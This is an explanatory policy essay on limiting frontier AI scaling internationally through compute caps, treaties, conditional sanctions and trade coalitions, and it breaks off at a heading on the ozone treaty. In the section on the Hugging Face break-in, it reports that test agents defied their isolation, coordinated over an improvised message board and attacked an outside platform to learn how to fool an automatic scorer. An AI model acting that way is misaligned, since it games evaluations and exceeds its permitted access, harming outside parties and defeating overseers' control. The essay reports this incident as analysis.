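# Treaties, conditional sanctions and soft power as means of limiting frontier AI scaling across countries

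## Why governments might limit AI scaling, and the instruments they have

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build them, and each generation has outdone the one before largely through scaling, which means using more computing power, data and research effort. Some researchers and company heads think continued scaling could produce systems that nobody can control. A government that agrees can restrict companies on its own territory, but it cannot legislate for companies abroad. If those companies keep scaling, a country that restricts its own falls behind and still faces the danger.

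A government that wants to limit AI scaling needs a way to influence other governments. It can sign a binding treaty with them, threaten penalties against countries that continue scaling, or use diplomacy and its own example to persuade them to adopt their own regulations. Whichever it chooses, the limit has to apply to something officials can see and count, which in practice is usually computing power.

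### Why computing power is the usual target

AI developers need data, algorithms (the procedures by which a model learns from the data) and computing power ("compute"). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why compute is the easiest of these to govern. Anyone with a copy of the data, algorithms or finished model can make another, but chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Compute is also easy to measure, and a handful of firms control the main steps in making the chips.

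Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It equals the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the seconds they run. One H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 100,000 of them work at 40% of that speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds and how long they ran can therefore work out the largest model that anyone could have trained there. This makes compute thresholds possible. A compute threshold is a rule, such as a duty to report, a licence requirement or a ban, that applies only above a stated amount of training compute.

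Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it at the end of 2025. But the 100,000 chips in the example above are only 0.5% of the world total. A global count accurate to within a few per cent could miss them entirely, so an inspector has to count site by site.

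Production is even more concentrated than ownership. The Dutch company ASML is the sole supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on silicon. Each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build, according to MacroPolo, a research site on China's economy. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and Samsung, in South Korea, is the only other firm that can make them at scale. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor working. Only Samsung, its South Korean rival SK Hynix and the American firm Micron make this memory. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package. Nvidia, at the end of this chain, is the dominant designer. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the share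 of the world's high-bandwidth memory going to Nvidia rose from roughly 45% at the start of 2024 to over 75% at the end of 2025.

Some of these links are more specific to AI than others. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output. Phones and personal computers take much of the remaining processor output. Cutting off high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging would therefore affect little besides AI, while cutting off advanced processors in general would provoke opposition from the whole electronics industry.

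Compute is still an imperfect target. Sastry and colleagues concede that better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with fewer chips, that some specialised models can be dangerous with little compute, and that controls give countries a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain. They argue that compute is nonetheless a better target than data or algorithms, and that governments have no other input of the same kind to control.

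### Why limits became a live question in 2026

Proposals to slow AI down go back at least to 2023. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that they made little sense then because models were too weak for anyone to learn from them how to control stronger ones. By September 2026 he wanted the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. Anthropic sells frontier models, so a slowdown would hurt its business. It would hurt less if rivals also had to slow down, as Amodei proposes.

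The most direct evidence on the first point is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data on performance, compute and staffing and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

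METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. A cap on compute will constrain a company less if it doubles its pace by other means. The acceleration was also hard to see from outside, so a government that relied on published figures would have learned of it late. Epoch AI's public benchmarks showed no speed-up as of August 2026, and Anthropic removed from METR's report most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

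The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, identifies two risks from faster AI research. The first is that dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, perhaps before defences against them exist. A model that helps someone design a virus can spread in a day, while a vaccine takes longer. The second is that people check less of the work once AI systems do most of it. IFP considers these risks plausible but hard to measure. It finds better support for the claim that automation is advancing, and cites statements by leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic that put full automation of AI research at 2028.

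The second point is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models, with reduced safeguards, on a set of hacking exercises. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents nevertheless used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The report concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it on exercises that had no solution. Early news reports had described an attempt to steal the answers to the test.

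The damage was small. The agents obtained some private data, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) nonetheless called the episode a "warning shot". Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over much of the internet, though he gives no calculation to support this.

The facts of the case are more useful than the forecast for designing limits. The model that drove the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a rule about releases would not have covered it. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did release, so a compute threshold low enough to cover the internal model would probably have covered Sol too. OpenAI was also slow to notice what its agents were doing. One of its teams had seen agents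 using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what that meant, and the company connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July. By then, Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion itself.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One early count listed 1,171 signatories, and IFP later reported over 1,300. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

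The signatories' one request is that the US government back joint work between countries on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" the most advanced automated AI development. They argue that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They add that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist.

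The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) observes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They propose no treaty, compute threshold or sanction, and they name no condition under which pacing should begin. Their text concerns automated AI research, which is narrower than scaling in general. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. But at least one, Leo Gao of OpenAI, went further than the text, adding a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

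Press summaries made the statement sound much more definite than a request for tools. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), for example, describes the signatories as urging a framework "capable of throttling AI development". The same article reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company helped to shape the wording. That may be one reason so many people from rival companies could sign it. The statement is good evidence that people inside the industry want governments to prepare, but weak evidence that they would accept any particular limit.

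IFP rightly criticizes the term "pacing" as vague. Its own version would set thresholds for risky kinds of automated research and push companies that cross one to move staff and chips into safety work or into spreading the use of existing AI. AI could still improve much faster under this plan than it does today. Amodei wants slower progress than the industry would otherwise make, but he too says that pacing does not mean halting training. A cap on training compute is a third policy, and someone can support any one of the three while rejecting the others.

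The statement is more definite about the problem than about the remedy. If no country will slow down alone, a government that wants limits has to change what other countries expect to gain or lose.

### From persuasion to coercion

The gentlest instrument is soft power, which is influence through attraction, reputation and the value of good relations, without threats or payment. A government might adopt strict rules at home, share its methods for testing models, and hope that other states follow with national self-regulation, meaning limits they adopt in their own law or policy although no treaty requires them to.

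Soft power excludes payments and threats, even when diplomats deliver them politely. A country that copied a safety rule because its own officials found it sensible has a reason to keep the rule after relations cool, while one that copied it for a subsidy has a reason to drop it when the money stops. Damage to a country's reputation is closer to a sanction, but it still counts as soft power if other governments simply think less of a country that breaks its word and become warier of new agreements with it. It becomes a sanction when they agree to cut the country's trade until it behaves.

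A binding treaty creates obligations under international law for the states that join it. It belongs in the middle of the scale because states choose whether to join, but cannot drop their obligations at will once they have. How coercive a treaty is depends on its text. Some treaties contain little beyond promises, while others add penalties for violations and verification, which is how parties check that the others are complying.

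A conditional sanction is more coercive. It is a penalty that a government threatens or imposes for specified conduct and lifts when the conduct stops. For example, a group of governments might refuse to sell AI chips to a country until it stops all training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and admits inspectors. The country then knows how to regain access to the chips. Permanent denial, in which the governments refuse to sell it chips whatever it does, may leave the country less able to scale but gives it no reason to choose restraint. An export control, which is a legal restriction on selling goods, software or technology abroad, can serve either purpose, and governments do not always make clear which they intend.

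### A two-country example

Numbers make it easier to see how these instruments differ. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to restrain their AI companies or race. The obvious pair is the United States and China, which already hold a bilateral dialogue on AI. In each cell of the table, the first number is what country A gets and the second is what country B gets.

| | B restrains | B races |
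|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 1 from restraint and 2 from racing. A gains 1 by racing either way, and so does B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although mutual restraint would give them 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. Trust doesn't solve it, because even a country certain of the other's restraint does better by racing.

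Now add a penalty for racing. If the chance of detection is *p* and the penalty is worth *F*, racing costs *p* × *F* on average, and restraint pays if

*p* × *F* > 1.

A penalty of 2 deters cheating only if the chance of detection is above 50%, and a penalty of 4 only if it is above 25%. If the penalty is below 1, even certain detection is not enough. Verification raises *p* and sanctions raise *F*, and since the two multiply, neither helps much when the other is close to zero. The threat must also be believable. If governments fail to impose sanctions half the time, a nominal penalty of 2 averages only 1, and even perfect inspection would not make it a deterrent.

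The effect of a penalty also depends on who enforces it. The formula assumes that any country that races is penalized, even when both race. If each country is instead the other's only enforcer and stops enforcing once it races, a sufficient penalty makes mutual restraint stable. But mutual racing is also stable, because a country that expects the other to race still gets 2 from racing and 1 from restraint. Mutual racing would no longer be stable if third countries kept enforcing a sufficient penalty.

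A bad reputation adds to the penalty. If a country caught racing also loses goodwill worth 0.5, a sanction of 2 becomes a total loss of 2.5, and the chance of detection needed for restraint falls from 50% to 40%. Good relations can matter even more if the two countries face the same choice every year. Suppose racing is always visible, and each country responds to it by racing every year from then on. A country that cheats gains 1 once, then loses 1 in every later year because it gets 2 instead of 3. Cheating leaves it worse off overall if it values each year more than half as much as the year before. The argument fails if a one-year lead in AI is decisive, because the winner then has no retaliation to fear.

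A country that races alone may share the danger it creates, because an AI system that escapes control does harm at home as well as abroad. If this lowers the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same, a country that expects restraint from the other gets 3 from restraint and only 2.5 from racing. Mutual restraint then holds without a penalty, provided that each side trusts the other. Without trust, both still race, because a country that expects the other to race gets 2 from racing and 1 from restraint.

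Let *q* be one country's estimate of the chance that the other will restrain. Restraint is then worth 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, and racing is worth 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 0.5*q*. Restraint is better when *q* is above two-thirds. Diplomacy can raise *q* through regular contact and a record of kept promises. Verification also raises it, because a country that can see the other's data centres does not have to guess whether the other is racing. A treaty can combine several instruments, since it states what counts as racing, provides for inspection and may authorise penalties.

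Diplomats can also try to change the payoffs, or at least what governments believe them to be. Whether a lone racer gets 4 or 2.5 depends on how dangerous the technology is and whether the danger stays abroad. If two governments jointly study an incident like the one at Hugging Face, they might agree on the lower figure. They might also conclude that the danger is manageable and the prize is worth having, which would leave diplomats little basis for persuading them to hold back.

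In the example, permanent denial lowers a country's payoff by 1 whether or not it races, so the gap between its two payoffs stays the same. Denial can still reduce scaling, but only because a country short of chips races less effectively and so gains less from racing.

Weak instruments can also add up. In the version where the lone racer gets 2.5, suppose any country that races faces a penalty of 2, with a 25% chance of detection. The expected penalty is 0.5, half of what would be needed for restraint in the original prisoner's dilemma. Here it lowers the probability of the other country's restraint at which a country would choose restraint itself, from two-thirds to one-third.

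## The case for a binding treaty that caps AI training

If only one country stops scaling, it gains very little time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China stopped together but let everyone else continue, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A halt therefore has to cover every country that could build a frontier model. It also needs inspections, because neither the American nor the Chinese government will trust the other to comply.

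Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. They argue that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably pursue human aims, which researchers call the alignment problem, and that people could not correct one that had already taken control. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. Scher and colleagues argue that governments demand strict precautions against disasters that are far smaller and less likely, for example in nuclear power.

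The argument fits the version of the two-country example in which a country that races alone endangers itself. The draft treaty's inspections are meant to create the trust this version requires, and its penalties are meant to deter leaders who still think they would benefit from winning the race.

MIRI's case for acting early is stronger than its case from the 10% figure, because a government can accept it without believing any particular estimate of extinction risk. Nobody can predict before training what a model will be able to do, so a safe limit has to be well below the level at which training becomes dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must control how people run it as well as what they train next, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. Chips also spread to more places each year. But governments would have to sign the treaty before anyone had demonstrated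 the danger, and Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign.

### What the thresholds would allow

The MIRI draft would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. It would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, assuming they run at half their top speed in a fast, low-precision number format. Reaching the lower threshold in one day would take about 117 H100s, and reaching the upper one would take about 11,700. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the previous section would pass the upper threshold in about seven hours, even at the slower speed assumed there.

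The cap is also low compared with existing models and would push new training well below the frontier. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, a model that anyone can download. By MIRI's count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low number partly to leave room for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same capability with less compute. They note that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below its members' existing fleets and required them to scrap dozens of warships.

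People could keep using models that predate the agreement, but the draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of any such model. Without this limit, a company could keep making a powerful existing model more capable. Governments cannot recall models that people have already downloaded, but they can stop anyone from using large amounts of compute to modify them.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, move it into a declared facility and register its location, chip types and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Private owners would keep their property. A large data centre could stay where it was, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger centre and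 use it remotely.

The figure of 16 is a compromise. Few private individuals own that much hardware, and hardware on that scale is too slow to be much use for a prohibited training run. But Scher and colleagues admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track. Inspectors would follow them from the factory to a declared data centre, and production would stop wherever tracking was impossible.

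### Why the draft also restricts research

A cap on compute does not stop models from improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After four years at that rate, 16 chips could do in nine days what takes them two years today. A single invention can have an even larger effect than a year of such progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of about seven. METR's findings at Anthropic also support this.

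The draft therefore bans or controls research that would make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. It covers methods for spreading one training run across many sites, which would help a developer avoid inspection, as well as better AI chips and ways of making them. Researchers could still work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and self-driving cars. For training runs between the two thresholds, developers could use only methods on an approved list.

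Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but defend those in their draft treaty as unavoidable. The ban would also cover teaching and publishing prohibited work. Its limits would be hard to define, because a better way of training a drug-discovery model may work just as well for a general-purpose one. The draft leaves such cases to a technical body, whose officials would have great power over what computer scientists may study.

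### Who decides, and what happens after a violation

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. The technical body would do the daily work under a director-general whom the Council appoints for four years. If delay would endanger security, the director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both Council members accepted it. Every training run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site, so a Chinese inspector could block an American company's run, and either country could block a run in Brazil.

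Other members would have little say. They could recommend amendments, but any amendment the Council agreed on would bind them too. MIRI had earlier favoured a central agency, as in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The newer draft relies more on the two powers' own intelligence services. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, would not sign. Scher and colleagues hope it would declare itself bound and admit inspectors, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

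A country that suspects another of hiding a data centre can ask for a challenge inspection, which gives the accused country 24 hours to open the site. But the Council must approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China can each veto an inspection of their own territory. Each can also block a formal finding that it violated the agreement, since that needs consensus too. The procedure would work against any other country, but between these two, which matter most, the agreement depends on continuous monitoring of declared sites, on espionage, and on what each might do by itself.

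After a complaint, the accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The Council could then order more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A member with credible evidence could also take protective action without the Council's prior approval. Except in emergencies, that member should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to publish its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

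Scher and colleagues spell out the use of force because they think a threat deters better when everyone knows the rules. That may be true for a small country with one hidden data centre, but neither China nor the United States seems likely to keep a promise not to retaliate after a strike on its own soil.

MIRI does not expect governments to accept all this at once, and outlines one possible path in five undated stages. The American and Chinese leaders would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and data centres, and warn each other before large training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate the limits and test inspection methods, and in the fourth the full agreement would take effect. The last stage is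 the halt, during which researchers would work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous. Arms control has often developed in stages, but this path leaves the cap until the fourth, and MIRI says that every year of delay makes the cap harder to enforce.

### Three other designs

The idea of a treaty cap is older than the MIRI draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), written with Akash Wasil, is much shorter and also has a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would let development continue unless AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, judged a model too dangerous. *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by the non-profit research group AI Futures Project, recommends slower development under American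 and Chinese supervision. In its year-by-year scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

| Design | What triggers the limit | Who decides | What remains allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, or research on a restricted list | The United States and China, by consensus | Existing models, smaller runs and research on particular applications |
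| Miotti | Training compute above 10²⁴ FLOP, or human-level AI at any compute | Member states at yearly conferences, later an international agency | Systems below 10²⁴ FLOP, with safety rules from 10²¹ |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A finding of unacceptable risk in a model above a compute threshold | AI safety institutes, with governments enforcing their decisions | Any model that satisfies the institutes |
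| AI Futures Project | A ceiling on capability, which rises over time | The United States and China jointly, each regulating its own companies | Commercial development below the ceiling, with published research methods |

Miotti's text sets the same limit as MIRI's, 10²⁴ FLOP, but bans the possession and use of systems above it as well as their development, so people would have to stop using DeepSeek's V3. Its safety rules begin at 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s reach in less than 18 hours. Enforcement is mostly left to later negotiation. Members would report their own large chip clusters and discuss in good faith a future agency and an inspection protocol. Any two countries could bring the treaty into force by ratifying it, even if neither had an AI industry.

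Scholefield and colleagues do not specify a compute threshold. They would let the institutes set and revise it, and would use it only to select models for scrutiny. Other proposals they reviewed would begin regulation at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Actual laws have been more lenient. The European Union's AI Act treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models above 10²⁶.

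The design proposed by Scholefield and colleagues is attractive because it would let a safe model go ahead however much compute it used, but it depends entirely on the tests. They quote the UK's institute as saying that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Their text is also unclear about inconclusive evidence. One sentence says the institutes must be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which would stop a doubtful model. The next says governments pause development if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which would let the same model continue. Today's tests would leave most hard cases in doubt, so the choice between these two rules matters more than the threshold.

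Another problem is that an institute may get full access only to models from its own country. The American institute would then judge American models, and other countries would have to accept its verdict. The proposal has no rule for settling disagreements between institutes.

Plan A is the least like a ban. Its designers think people can delay superintelligence until the world is ready but cannot prevent it, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026). In their scenario, the two governments declare their chips and pause all new training runs while they negotiate. Training then resumes, and frontier companies must publish their algorithms and training methods so that everyone can see what the others are doing. The companies would keep the trained models private, because a secret project could use a stolen or published model to catch up.

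Alexander (2026), who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes in *Introducing Plan A* how the two countries would raise the capability ceiling together from the early 2030s and pause in the middle of the decade, when AI matched the best human experts. Large numbers of these systems would then work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told 80,000 Hours in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the pause could continue indefinitely if this work failed. The scenario is slow only compared with an uncontrolled race, since the economy roughly doubles every year. The designers give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

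*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing but gives no procedure for making decisions. This gap is serious because the cap has to change over time. If China wanted to raise it and the United States did not, MIRI's consensus rule would keep it the same. Plan A's designers say that governments would discuss research they disliked "and perhaps agree to ban it".

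The AI Futures Project has since suggested other triggers. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which followed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement by a week, it proposes that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Another option is to let only models at least nine months old assist with AI research. The proposals are for American law, but the group considers them promising for international use too. They would slow development without setting a maximum size for a training run.

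MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about time. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes Plan A's designers comparing it with a complete halt, which they call "Plan S". They would prefer the halt if the deal were stable and stronger AI did little to help with safety research. But they expect a halt to collapse within about a decade, so they want to use the deal to build systems that can help solve alignment before the deal ends. Scher and colleagues answer that early human-level systems may be misaligned or too weak to solve the problem, and that anything stronger is more dangerous to build. Neither side has much evidence, because nobody has yet run such a treaty or built such systems under one.

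### How a treaty would end

Most work on these treaties concerns their restrictions, but Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks what should end a treaty. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a compute cap, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. He distinguishes conditions that end the agreement from conditions that only relax it, for example by raising the cap. Governments can relax a cap gradually by raising it in steps until it no longer restricts anyone.

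Finke examined eight earlier cases, including nuclear arms treaties, the Washington Naval Treaty, the ban on biological weapons, the Paris climate agreement and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. None defines a success condition that would end the treaty. Their exit clauses mostly cover countries that want to leave early. Several arms treaties let a member leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The START treaty on nuclear weapons had a 15-year term that could be extended. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no time limit and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

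An AI treaty therefore needs something new. Finke grades the candidate conditions on how accurately they track the danger, how easily everyone can tell they have been met, and how much freedom they leave each state. He also considers precedent, but gives it the least weight. The grades are his own judgement.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Ease of verification | National freedom | Main difficulty |
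|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Limits may outlast the danger |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | Companies can prepare to race when it arrives |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Someone could stage an incident to keep the limits |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | A state whose participation is essential can block it |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Experts do not agree on what is enough |

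Most people would want to measure progress in preparedness, but it is the hardest to define. Governments could ask a council of experts whether the risk has fallen far enough, but a government that disagreed with the council about unemployment or extinction would resent being bound by its answer. A technical test looks more objective, but relying on one could lead governments to relax a treaty's limits too soon. Finke describes a test in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

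Finke would impose the cap at once and settle the conditions for lifting it later. He takes the idea of postponement from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first agreed to do research and settled on specific measures later, but AI moves too fast to postpone the cap itself. The treaty would run for five years. It would set up a new organisation at the start to propose conditions during that time, covering catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes control. The members would then decide whether to accept them. If they could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

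Finke would also allow a member to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He worries that a country outside the treaty could buy enough chips to match the leaders and start building a data centre. He sets the notice at four months because the fastest such construction so far took about that long, and members should be able to resume training before the outsider is ready. If no outsider could plausibly catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

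### Could it become permanent, or end too soon?

The MIRI draft has no time limit, and loosening its cap requires consensus. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the cap in place indefinitely, perhaps because the freeze suited it commercially. Scher and colleagues regard the difficulty of loosening as a protection against short-term pressure. They add that leaders can shorten a long halt if alignment proves easier than expected, and they provide for a review conference every three years. In the accompanying paper, they suggest lifting the restrictions after alignment researchers have had years of demonstrated success and experts agree that the methods work, but the articles of the agreement do not oblige anyone to lift the cap when those conditions are met.

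Some also fear that governments would use the monitoring of chips and researchers to control their citizens. Scher and colleagues accept that this could happen, and propose narrow powers and multilateral controls. They think the alternative is worse, since a successful race might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history.

Finke's time limit addresses the problem of permanence by ending the treaty after five years unless its members agree on conditions or an extension. This favors whichever country most wants to resume scaling, because it can reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of members could approve the conditions instead. That would prevent a single country from blocking agreement, but a powerful country that lost the vote might leave. Five years may also be too short to solve alignment, according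 to Scher and colleagues, although they think a pause of that length could substantially reduce the risk.

A treaty that collapsed early could be worse than no treaty. Companies would still be making chips during the slowdown, and Kokotajlo expects that a race which resumed after a failed deal could start with 10 or even 100 times as much compute. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, compares this stock of chips to fuel that a spark could ignite. How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a treaty. If an ordinary race is already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one adds little risk, but it could add a great deal if the danger is 10% and a shortage of compute would have kept progress gradual.

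Plan A is designed so that the extra chips do not outlast the deal. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could quickly seize them. The owner would destroy the chips rather than let that happen. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. The designers call this "mutually assured compute destruction". Thomas Larsen, one of the designers, accepts that building up so much compute is a good idea only if the destruction mechanism and the inspections are both reliable.

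Scher and colleagues mention remote switches and data centres abroad as options, but leave them out of their draft treaty. The draft would let the Council limit yearly chip production, which would leave less compute for a later race. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still attack its data centres.

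The two notice periods have opposite purposes. Finke wants a member to be able to resume training quickly if an outsider threatens to overtake it, and warns that a country with no acceptable way to leave is more likely to cheat. MIRI wants enough time to ensure that a country that leaves cannot resume training. Its clause would make the agreement harder to abandon, but would also give a government that doubted the danger more reason not to sign.

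## The case for a coalition that penalises countries outside the agreement

A treaty binds only the countries that sign it, and any government that expects to gain from the others' restraint has a reason not to sign. A coalition of states that accept limits and treat members better than non-members can start without every country's consent. Its members restrain their own AI companies and refuse to sell chips to outsiders or buy AI services from them. They may later cut other trade. A government that cares nothing about AI risk might still join, because it would lose more by staying out than by accepting the limits.

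In the two-country example, a penalty could reliably end mutual racing if third countries kept enforcing it, but not if each country was the other's only enforcer. A coalition lets third countries act together, and some of them have unusual power over AI. A superpower that lost access to Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chip factories and South Korean memory could not replace them quickly.

### When a country would join

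Suppose that restraint would cost a country 3, in lost profits and military strength, and that losing all its foreign trade would cost it 10. Suppose too that the loss is proportional to the trade cut off. If coalition members account for a share *s* of the country's trade and stop trading with it, staying out costs 10*s*. The country joins when

10*s* > 3,

that is, when members hold more than 30% of its trade.

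Every country that joins raises this share for the countries still outside. In the table, countries A, B and C each do 10% of their trade with each of the other two.

| Country | Trade with founders | Trade with earlier joiners | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | none | 4.0 |
| B | 25% | 10% | 3.5 |
| C | 12% | 20% | 3.2 |

The founders alone can bring in only A. B would lose 2.5 by refusing to join them, which is less than it would lose by accepting restraint. Once A has joined, B would lose 3.5 by refusing, so it joins too. C trades little with the founders and joins only because A and B have.

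The cascade depends on the size of the founding group. If one founder drops out and A's trade with the rest falls to 28%, A would lose only 2.8 by staying out, so it stays out. B and C then stay out as well, even if neither ever traded with the founder that left. Yet if A and B both joined, members would account for 38% of A's trade and 35% of B's, and neither would regret joining. The same countries can end up with a wide coalition or with none beyond the founders, depending on what each expects the others to do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that linking trade to a shared benefit such as a stable climate produces, at best, a coordination game of this kind.

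A superpower that opposed the coalition could also pay countries to stay out. Once all the founders have joined, A loses 4 by staying out and 3 by joining, so any payment above 1 keeps it out. Paying A also keeps B and C out, at no extra cost. If the superpower waited until all three were members, the coalition would account for 60% of A's trade, and A would need more than 3 to leave. An opponent should therefore act early, and a coalition should try to launch with many members at once.

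### Why the ozone treaty tipped

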